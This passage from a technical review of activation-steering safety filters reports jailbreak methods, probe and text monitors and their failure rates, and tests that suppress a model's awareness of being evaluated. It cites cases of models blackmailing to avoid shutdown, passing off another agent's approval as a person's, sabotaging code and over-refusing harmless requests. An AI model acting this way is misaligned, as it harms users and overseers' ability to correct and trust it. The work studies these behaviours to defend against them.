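| Cap at 1 | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 3.0 |
| Project out | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Subtract 8 | (−4, 3, 1) | −4 | 0 |

After projection the detector reads zero, but the later component still receives half of its original signal. In general, projection leaves it with

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (u \cdot r)(r \cdot h)$$

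so the edit affects the component only as far as $u$ and $r$ overlap. Here $u \cdot r$ is 0.6. If it were zero, the component would receive exactly what it received before.

Whether the behaviour changes depends on the reading at which the component acts. Capping and projection both stop it if that threshold is 3.5, but neither does if it is 2. To bring the component's reading down to zero by moving only along the flagged direction, the filter would have to subtract 8, which would drive the detector to −4, a value the model may never produce on its own. Projecting out $u$ instead would bring the component's reading to zero and give $(1.12, -0.84, 1)$, on which the detector still reads 1.12. A real model has many later components, each reading in its own directions, which the developer rarely knows.

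### Steering only when a condition holds

A filter that steers every input towards refusal makes a model refuse almost everything. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter as a baseline on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The filter defeated at least 99% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) on each model, but a Gemma model's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 63.8% to 2.4%.

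One remedy is a gate, which switches the steering on only when the input meets a condition. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call their version CAST. It uses two vectors, a condition vector $c$ to recognise harmful prompts and a behaviour vector $v$ to induce refusal:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

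Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and whether the gate opens above or below it. Once the condition is met, the model adds $v$ at every later step. Using separate vectors for detection and intervention means that neither has to work well for both.

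On 450 harmful prompts, CAST raised a Qwen model's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7%, while its refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 2.2%. A Hermes model's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or requests for legal opinions. If they reverse the comparison, the model refuses everything outside one permitted subject, such as health.

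However, the harmless test prompts came from the same public collection as the harmless training prompts. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on maths problems, all three of their models scored zero. They think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. CAST was a rival to their own method, and they may not have found its best settings, but a gate tuned on one kind of harmless text can still misfire on another.

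SafeSwitch splits the condition in two. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, reasoned that a harmful reply requires both a harmful request and a model that goes along with it. They trained a probe for each and multiplied the two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

If the model is about to refuse anyway, the product is low and the system does nothing. If the product exceeds 0.5 after the model has written three tokens, SafeSwitch adds a learned set of weights, the refusal head, to the final step that converts activations into token scores. Because this leaves existing activations unchanged, it affects which words the model produces but not what the model has already computed about the request. SafeSwitch is therefore closer to blocking than to suppression.

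On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, compliance fell from 58% to 7% for a Llama model and from 81% to 8% for a Ministral model. The gate also prevented much of the over-refusal that the refusal head caused when it was always on. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the Ministral model answered 79% with no safeguard, 2% with the refusal head always on, and 55.5% with SafeSwitch. SafeSwitch therefore still made the model refuse many harmless requests that it would otherwise have answered.

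The safety figures also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on requests from the benchmarks they used for testing. When they trained it only on a different benchmark, the Llama model complied with 30% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 7%. Another benefit is that the refusals became more helpful. On the Llama model, the share that gave reasons or offered an alternative rose from 33% to 70%.

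### Sparing harmless inputs by construction

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, does without an on-off gate. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself, using a matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. To achieve the former, they collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and look for directions $x$ in which none of those activations extends at all. These directions make up the null space of $H_b$. They are also the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ whose eigenvalue is zero, since for any such $x$

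$$x^\top H_b H_b^\top x = \lVert H_b^\top x \rVert^2 = 0$$

and a vector of length zero has only zeros in it. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ deletes everything in an activation except its extent in the unused directions. So $P h = 0$ for every harmless activation in the sample. The researchers then fit a second matrix $\tilde\Delta$ by least squares, so that $\tilde\Delta P h \approx r$ for harmful activations, and set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

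Suppose a model's activations each have three numbers, and harmless prompts always give zero in the third place. $P$ then keeps only the third number. A harmless activation of $(4, 3, 0)$ stays the same, while a harmful one of $(4, 3, 1)$ moves towards refusal.

With real data, few if any directions are completely unused. AlphaSteer treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless activations move a little. The guarantee also covers only harmless inputs that resemble the sample. The activations of an unusual but innocent request might extend into the supposedly unused directions, and AlphaSteer would then steer them too.

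AlphaSteer raised the average share of attacks defeated across seven kinds of jailbreak. The task score is the average of two maths tests, an instruction-following test, and a test of whether the model answers harmless questions that sound unsafe.

| Model | Attacks defeated, no defence | With AlphaSteer | Task score, no defence | With AlphaSteer | Refusal vector always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
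| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 2.4% |

It did worst against requests written in cipher, defeating only 63% of these attacks on the Llama model. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) returns to a gate but sets the steering strength separately for each token, so a developer can see which tokens caused the steering. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, although it had excellent results on that model in its own developers' tests. CAST also did well until a rival group tested it on maths. Results from a method's own developers are therefore weak evidence about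 how it compares with the alternatives.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

The best-known use of capping maintains a wanted state instead of suppressing an unwanted one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions while playing 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a ghost or a demon. They averaged the activations for all the roles the model fully took on and subtracted the result from the average for its ordinary, helpful manner. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis. A model that moves away from the Assistant end becomes more likely to take on another character, sometimes a harmful one.

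Long conversations could move a model along this axis even when no one was trying to manipulate it. Models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a Llama model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum extent along the axis $v$:

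$$h' = h - \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\, v$$

With a minimum of 2, the formula adds one unit of $v$ to an activation whose extent is 1 and leaves an activation whose extent is 3 unchanged. A filter that limits a flagged direction uses the same formula with max in place of min, as in the worked example.

The limit was set so that a quarter of a large set of responses fell below it. This was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so the cap probably changes many normal replies slightly. It had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once, namely layers 46 to 53 of 64 in a Qwen model and 56 to 71 of 80 in a Llama model.

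Harmful responses to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time on undefended models, so many still work after the reduction. The researchers also chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller for new attacks.

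In earlier experiments on the same axis, Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant end by simple addition. The steered models mostly still answered, but with something harmless, whereas an ordinary block would have given the user nothing. When told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, an unsteered Llama model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one proposed boycotts and reports to regulators.

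The limit doesn't transfer well between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis in 31 languages from the same Qwen model. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The model's ordinary state was above the English limit only in English. Applying that limit would therefore alter the model's default behaviour in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with the least text online.

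Steering itself transferred better. Across nine languages, Yoo and colleagues reduced harmful assistance from 51% to 23% by steering strongly towards the Assistant end, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Nobody checked the machine translations they used, but the gap between English and the other languages is too consistent to ignore. A developer who caps activations needs to measure the normal range separately for each language, and perhaps for each kind of task.

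### A matched comparison

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) compared steering with ordinary safety training on the same three models, two Qwen and one Llama, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Each method learned from the same 5,406 examples, and each example contained a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe reply.

The safety training was direct preference optimization, which changes the weights so that the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. The other methods left the weights alone and steered all inputs:

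- **Contrastive activation addition** adds the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe replies.
- **Probe steering** adds the direction of a linear probe trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones.
- **Flow steering** uses a small network, trained to carry activations from the unsafe region towards the safe one, so the edit depends on where the activation starts.

The researchers measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that got usable help, under two jailbreaks. One, called AIM, tells the model to play a harmful character. The other forbids the phrases models normally use to refuse. They then fine-tuned every model on 20,000 harmless instructions and tested again, without repeating the safety training or recalculating the steering. The table gives averages over the three models.

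| Method | AIM, before | AIM, after | Refusal phrases forbidden, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 0.411 | 0.735 | 0.288 | 0.394 | 0.205 | 0.169 |
| Preference training | 0.027 | 0.436 | 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.277 | 0.175 |
| Contrastive addition | 0.407 | 0.739 | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.164 |
| Probe steering | 0.409 | 0.735 | 0.289 | 0.391 | 0.203 | 0.164 |
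| Flow steering | 0.308 | 0.602 | 0.198 | 0.358 | 0.281 | 0.308 |

Preference training almost eliminated harmful compliance at first. Flow steering reduced it by a quarter under AIM, and the two simpler methods had almost no effect. Harmless fine-tuning then undid much of the protection. Under AIM, the preference-trained models ended up slightly worse than the original models before fine-tuning, but much better than fine-tuned models with no safeguard. Steering was no more resistant to fine-tuning overall. Flow steering also ended up with the highest refusal rate on harmless requests, at 30.8%.

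The models differed widely around these averages. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's harmful compliance under AIM rose from 0.067 to 0.869 with preference training and from 0.118 to 0.927 with flow steering. The Llama model's rose only from 0 to 0.029 with preference training, and fell from 0.153 to 0.099 with flow steering. The flow steering result for Llama also depended on the layer. Before fine-tuning, steering at layer 8 looked better than steering at layer 16, but fine-tuning raised harmful compliance at layer 8 from 0.077 to 0.712, so a developer who chose the layer from the earlier results would have chosen the wrong one.

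The side effects also varied between models. Flow steering reduced the smallest model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58% to 43% but barely changed the scores of the two larger models.

Stronger steering did not reliably reduce harmful compliance. In a separate check on the Llama model, contrastive addition at layer 16 raised harmful compliance from 0.388 to 0.618 as the strength increased, although its vector was meant to point towards safety. Flow steering at layer 8 lowered it from 0.396 to 0.260 at a moderate strength but raised it to 0.474 at a higher strength. The researchers built these vectors from fewer examples than in the main test, but the results still show that a vector intended to make a model safer may not do so.

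Guan and colleagues next compared probes with monitors that read the text, on replies from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. One text monitor was a language model they fine-tuned, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier. The ranking score below is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful reply above a random safe one. The other columns cover replies in progress, where the monitor can raise an alarm at any point. The rolling probe uses its highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens.

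| Monitor | Ranking score, full replies | Harmful replies caught in progress | Safe replies flagged in progress | Typical point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

The text monitors were slightly better on finished replies. On replies in progress, Qwen3Guard caught the most and gave the earliest warning, while the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms, 3 against 10 among 172 safe replies. That gap could easily shrink in a larger test. The difference in extra computation is not in doubt, because Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as the rolling probe.

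The probes' thresholds produced more false alarms than intended. The researchers set them using only 51 safe replies, aiming for false alarms on 5% of finished replies. On new replies, the rolling probe flagged 12% and the mean-pooled probe flagged 19%, compared with about 6% for each of the text monitors.

A final experiment used the rolling probe to decide when to intervene on finished replies. For the fine-tuned 14-billion-weight model with preference training, average harmful compliance under the two jailbreaks was 0.500. Blocking every flagged reply reduced it to 0.042 and raised over-refusal only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged replies also gave 0.042, with over-refusal of 12.0%, but worked less consistently on other models. With flow steering in place of preference training, blocking reduced harmful compliance from 0.639 to 0.056.

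Responding to the probe's alarm with stronger flow steering gave inconsistent results, and at some thresholds harmful compliance went up. The same detector triggered both blocking and steering, so its accuracy can't explain why blocking did better. Blocking after a correct alarm always removes the harmful reply, while steering removes it only if it changes what the model goes on to write.

For a developer who only wants to keep harmful text from users, this is a good reason to block. On the smallest model, blocking reduced harmful compliance under AIM from 0.185 to 0.022, whether Qwen3Guard or the rolling probe triggered it. The probe saved no computation in these tests, because the researchers had to run every finished reply through the separate 32-billion-weight model to obtain activations.

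The evidence has important gaps. The attackers did not adapt to the safeguards, and the system held back each reply until it was complete, which many products can't do. Guan and colleagues also did not test projection, capping, AlphaSteer or any other method that spares harmless inputs. Blocking, however accurate the detector is, doesn't help a developer who needs the model to carry on without a flagged state.

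Steering was competitive with preference training when safety data were scarce but good. In a test on the smallest model, with refusal phrases forbidden, flow steering trained on 200 carefully filtered pairs of replies gave harmful compliance of 0.274, against 0.335 for preference training on the same pairs. The two were about level at 500 pairs, but by 2,000 preference training was far ahead, at 0.128 against 0.269. With all 5,406 filtered pairs, preference training reached 0.003 and flow steering 0.256. Flow steering did much worse with all 63,094 unfiltered pairs, at 0.353, than with the 200 filtered ones.

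## What is lost when the suppressed concept is part of the reasoning

Unlike blocking, editing activations works only if the model does better without the flagged state, and often it doesn't. A model has to represent poison to refuse to help a poisoner, and fraud to warn someone about it. It also needs some representation of being tested to discuss or report a test honestly.

### A concept is not an intent

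An activation can represent the concept of deception even when the model isn't going to deceive anyone. A deception detector may fire when the model is planning a lie, but also when it identifies someone else's lie or writes dialogue for a con artist in a novel.

A more accurate detector of the concept doesn't solve this. Suppose that, out of one million conversations, 20,000 involve deception only as a subject, and in another 100 the model deceives the user. A perfect detector would fire 20,100 times, but only 0.5% of those detections would concern the model's own conduct. The other 20,000 detections would be correct, since the model does represent deception each time, but the filter would make a mistake if it treated them as signs of bad intent.

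Suppose a man writes to an assistant: "My grandson Daniel just texted from a new number. He's lost his phone and needs £1,800 for rent tonight, and he doesn't want his mum to know. Can you help me reply, and remind me how to make a bank transfer?" As the model reads the message, a filter detects the concept of deception in its internal computations and removes that concept from then on.

| Step | With the concept | With the concept suppressed |
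|---|---|---|
| Reading | New number, urgent, secret, wants money | The same |
| Interpreting | Someone may be posing as Daniel | Daniel has lost his phone |
| Planning | Don't pay yet; ring Daniel's old number | Help him pay in time |
| Writing | A warning | A kind reply and correct transfer instructions |

Here the suppression worked. The detector's reading fell, the behaviour changed, and the model stopped working out that someone might be lying, so the man loses £1,800. A classifier that looks for deceptive text would pass the reply, because it contains no deception.

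A developer can make the detector narrower by training it on hard negatives in which someone other than the model is deceptive. That should reduce mistaken edits. But if the model uses the same representation for its own deception and other people's, editing that representation will affect both, however well the detector distinguishes them.

### Reading what a model is poised to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a large study of such shared representations, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

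Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The later layers pass that change on to the final activations of token $t$ and of every token after it. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect. The researchers averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

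To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last step, where norm rescales the result and $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. In a single text, an activation might make the model more likely to say a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels these effects, leaving directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, now or later. Each token in the vocabulary gets one direction per layer.

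These directions carry steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers then measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a similar swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

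One representation can also serve several purposes. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 swaps, the method worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, calls this meaningful evidence of reuse but not of perfect control. If the model's planning and its warnings both use one representation of deception, a filter can't suppress it in the planning without also suppressing it in the warnings.

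About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether the rest mattered, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for unspoken reasoning steps separately, by averaging activations, and split each direction into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held 85 to 90% of the variation, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed. A probe could therefore read a concept mainly from a part of the activation that the reasoning barely uses, which is another reason why a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one to suppress.

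### Fluent text without the reasoning

The researchers next removed the ten most active lens directions at each token by projecting them out across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the edit would affect its reasoning and not just its vocabulary. A wider band made the ablation heavier.

Under heavy ablation, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-word predictions on ordinary documents changed much less. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translation, analogies, trivia and writing sonnets.

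When the edit changed ordinary text, it was usually where the model had needed to infer something from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. The edited model wrote something plausible but generic instead. The reply to Daniel's grandfather would fail in the same way, by giving an answer that suits most people who ask how to send their grandson money but doesn't suit him.

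The ablation harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because it could reread its intermediate steps. A developer who tests a filter only on problems with written reasoning may therefore underestimate the damage. The experiment shows which kinds of task are at risk, but it removed ten directions at every token, far more than a filter for one concept would. A real filter should therefore do much less harm to tasks that don't involve its concept.

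### One fact, two routes

Suppression can also remove a model's ability to talk about something while leaving a use of it intact. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming the language, and swapped the lens direction for that language with another's while the model read the question that followed. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
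|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence inserted in it | Spotted | Spotted |

The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, but the model relied on it only to name the language or to answer a further question about it. However, the swap covered only the question and left the passage's stored keys and values unchanged, so the model may have copied the language from them.

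In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model text with lines of about 46 characters and changed every lens reading in the forties to one in the sixties, at every token. When asked for the line length, the model answered 65 instead of 46. But when it continued the text, it broke its lines in the same place as before. No numbers had appeared in the lens during that task, so the model must have been tracking the length in some other form.

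The researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. If so, a filter built on these directions could remove a model's ability to detect and describe deception without affecting well-practised deceptive behaviour. The researchers tested languages and line lengths, not deception, so this is only a possibility.

### The same words in opposite situations

The study also includes audits in which the lens showed similar words for very different conduct. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for news and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded a research team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results. The model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In another, Opus 4.6 had a second agent approve one of its actions, then wrote a message presenting the approval as if a person had given it. The lens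 showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, adds a case in which a user mentioned taking a hazardous dose of medication and didn't seem to realise the risk. The words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading. Nobody ablated them to see whether the warning would disappear, but a filter against dangerous content would be acting on the same state that a good answer depends on.

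Context can make such a reading more informative. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. On an ordinary coding request, the lens readings at the start of its reply included "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately", while an unmodified model's readings included nothing similar. Nothing in the request explained those words, so they are much stronger evidence of the model's intent than they would be if the user had asked about a forged invoice.

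Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) is the most useful outside check on the study. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote it at Anthropic's request. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to part of it. In some of the study's experiments, changing an unspoken step in a model's reasoning changed its answer, and he found these results especially hard to explain any other way.

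He has more doubts about the lens as a practical tool. It can find only concepts that match a single token, and he expects many false positives. He would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them. He also thinks errors in the directions matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them, which may be his most important reservation for someone building a suppression filter. An ablation along an inexact direction removes only a fraction of the concept. Pushing harder in the opposite direction can make up for that, but it also adds more of the error.

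Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on several languages but not those on planned rhymes or arithmetic, possibly because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, perhaps because the facts they chose were too easy. The basic finding looks solid, but its details may not hold for other models.

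### Suppressing the awareness of a test

Developers already use suppression in the safety tests they run before releasing a model. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so testers suppress the model's evaluation awareness and run the test again.

The clearest success is an experiment with a known right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints when someone was testing it but not in ordinary use. Type hints are optional notes that state what kind of data each variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described this habit and named a cue that always meant a test, then rewarded the habit directly. They took their steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, so the vector couldn't simply encode "no type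 hints". With steering, the model wrote code as if in ordinary use, even when the cue was present.

This is good evidence that suppression can affect a belief and not just the words that express it. But type hints are harmless, and a model doesn't need to think about tests to decide whether a request is dangerous. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when the model also uses the suppressed state to make its judgement.

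Gurnee and colleagues tested such a case with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Early on, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated about 30 directions for such words, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "sham", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. In most of the edited runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

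The rise is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Nanda points out that the edit might simply stop the model from writing words such as "test". That alone could change the model's decision, since its later text depends on what it has already written. The ablation may also have removed some of the model's general ability to notice that something is wrong, along with its belief that it was in a test. The ablated words included "fake", "sham" and "fals", and "fake" and "false" were among the words in the lens when Opus 4.5 spotted the fabricated news. Ablating an equal number of unrelated but active words would help to show how much of the rise comes from removing the belief.

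Anthropic also ran inhibition tests on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and reported them in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's conclusion that inhibiting evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz agrees that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much.

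Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party digest of the model's system card, inhibition made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and misbehaviour stayed below that of unsteered Opus 4.6. The model may have been holding back in tests. Alternatively, inhibition may have made harmful requests harder to recognise, which would also increase cooperation with misuse without necessarily affecting deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. These explanations have opposite implications for how the model will behave in real use.

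### The same suppression, opposite results

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) show in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* how much the result depends on the model. They trained probes on passages in which three models reasoned about whether someone was testing them, and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken this awareness. On a standard set of harmful requests, weakening it reduced stated awareness to zero in all three models.

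Next they gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required calling a tool, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one with a real institution and the other with an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Institution | Unedited | Edited to be less aware | Edited to be more aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
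| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Making Qwen3 less aware that it was being tested doubled how often it completed harmful tasks involving real institutions. The same kind of edit made the other two models somewhat safer. All three completed harmful tasks more often when the institution was invented, so recognizing a test may make a model more likely to comply, because nobody will get hurt, or it may make the model more careful. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change on two other sets of requests, where a language model judged whether the reply complied, so the effect may be specific to tasks with tools.

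*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* offers an explanation based on two kinds of remarks that models write about tests. In one, the model writes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and in the other, that the user is testing its boundaries. Under every steering condition, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote the first kind of remark than when it wrote the second. To test whether the remarks caused this difference, the experimenters inserted them into reasoning that had originally contained none. Ten of the 11 remarks they tried shifted compliance in the expected direction.

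A single figure for how much awareness a filter removed can therefore hide the filter's effect on compliance. Suppose a model mentions a test of its abilities in 20% of replies and complies in 80% of those, mentions a test of its boundaries in another 20% and complies in 40% of those, and complies in 60% of the rest. Overall compliance is 60%. A filter that turns every reply mentioning a boundary test into an ordinary one halves the mentions of tests and raises compliance to 64%. A filter that instead turns every reply mentioning an ability test into an ordinary one also halves the mentions, but lowers compliance to 56%.

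Counting what models write about tests can also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%, though Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted less often (reported in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). Probes don't yet solve this problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found almost no correlation, prompt by prompt, between a probe's reading and what six open models wrote about being tested.

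### When harmless steering weakens refusal

Conversely, an edit unrelated to safety can affect a model's safeguards. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of steering that a developer might use to make a product more helpful. One reduced needless refusals, and the other made the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both worked as intended on three older models. For example, Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its rate of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

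The researchers then sent 400 plainly worded harmful requests without any jailbreak. Both kinds of steering made all three models more likely to comply. Steering against refusals raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, which isn't very surprising, since the edit was meant to make refusal less likely and applied to every input. Steering for JSON output raised Llama-2-7B's rate from zero to 11.5%. This is more worrying, because a developer who steers for a data format would see no reason to repeat the safety tests.

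All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. But in any model, the components that help produce a refusal may read directions that overlap with the edited one. A filter that suppresses a concept could therefore unintentionally weaken refusals too.

### What to measure before and after

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, by running the safety tests with and without it and repeating them whenever the vector, the layers it is applied to, or its strength changes. For a filter that suppresses a concept, those tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary tasks.

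Tests of a filter should also include tasks that need the suppressed concept. For a deception filter, the developer could collect pairs of messages that differ only in whether they are a scam, and measure how often the model warns the user about each kind. The filter should not make warnings about scams less frequent, or warnings about genuine messages common. Some tasks should need the concept of deception only as an unstated intermediate step, and the model should answer part of the set without writing out its reasoning, because written steps can compensate for the damage. If the filter acts only on some inputs, the developer should report results for those inputs separately, or thousands of unedited replies will hide the effect.

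Control edits help separate the effect of losing the concept from general disruption. The developer can remove a random direction, and then an unrelated concept that is equally active, with edits of the same size. If harmful compliance rises just as much in these runs, removing the target concept isn't the cause. Checking for broken output at each edit strength also helps. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some combinations of layer and strength, and a careless count could record those as refusals.

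Small tests can miss rare misbehaviour, just as they can miss rare false alarms. In the blackmail experiment, the edited model resorted to blackmail in 7% of runs, so a developer who ran it only 20 times would have had about a 22% chance of seeing no blackmail. With 50 runs, that chance falls to about 2%.

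## Testing whether the flagged information is gone

To check whether the flagged information is gone, a developer needs a detector that the filter wasn't designed to defeat. The probe used to build the filter can't show this, because ablating its direction makes the probe give the same output whatever else the activation contains.

### Training a fresh probe

The usual test is to train a new probe on activations that have already passed through the filter:

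1. Run labelled examples through the model with the filter on, and save the filtered activations.
2. Train a new linear probe on them, and score it on examples that neither the filter nor the probe has seen.
3. Train a small nonlinear network on the same activations.
4. Repeat at later layers, which may restore the information, and at other tokens, which the edit may not have touched.
5. Repeat with random edits of the same size, to see how much of any change is general damage.

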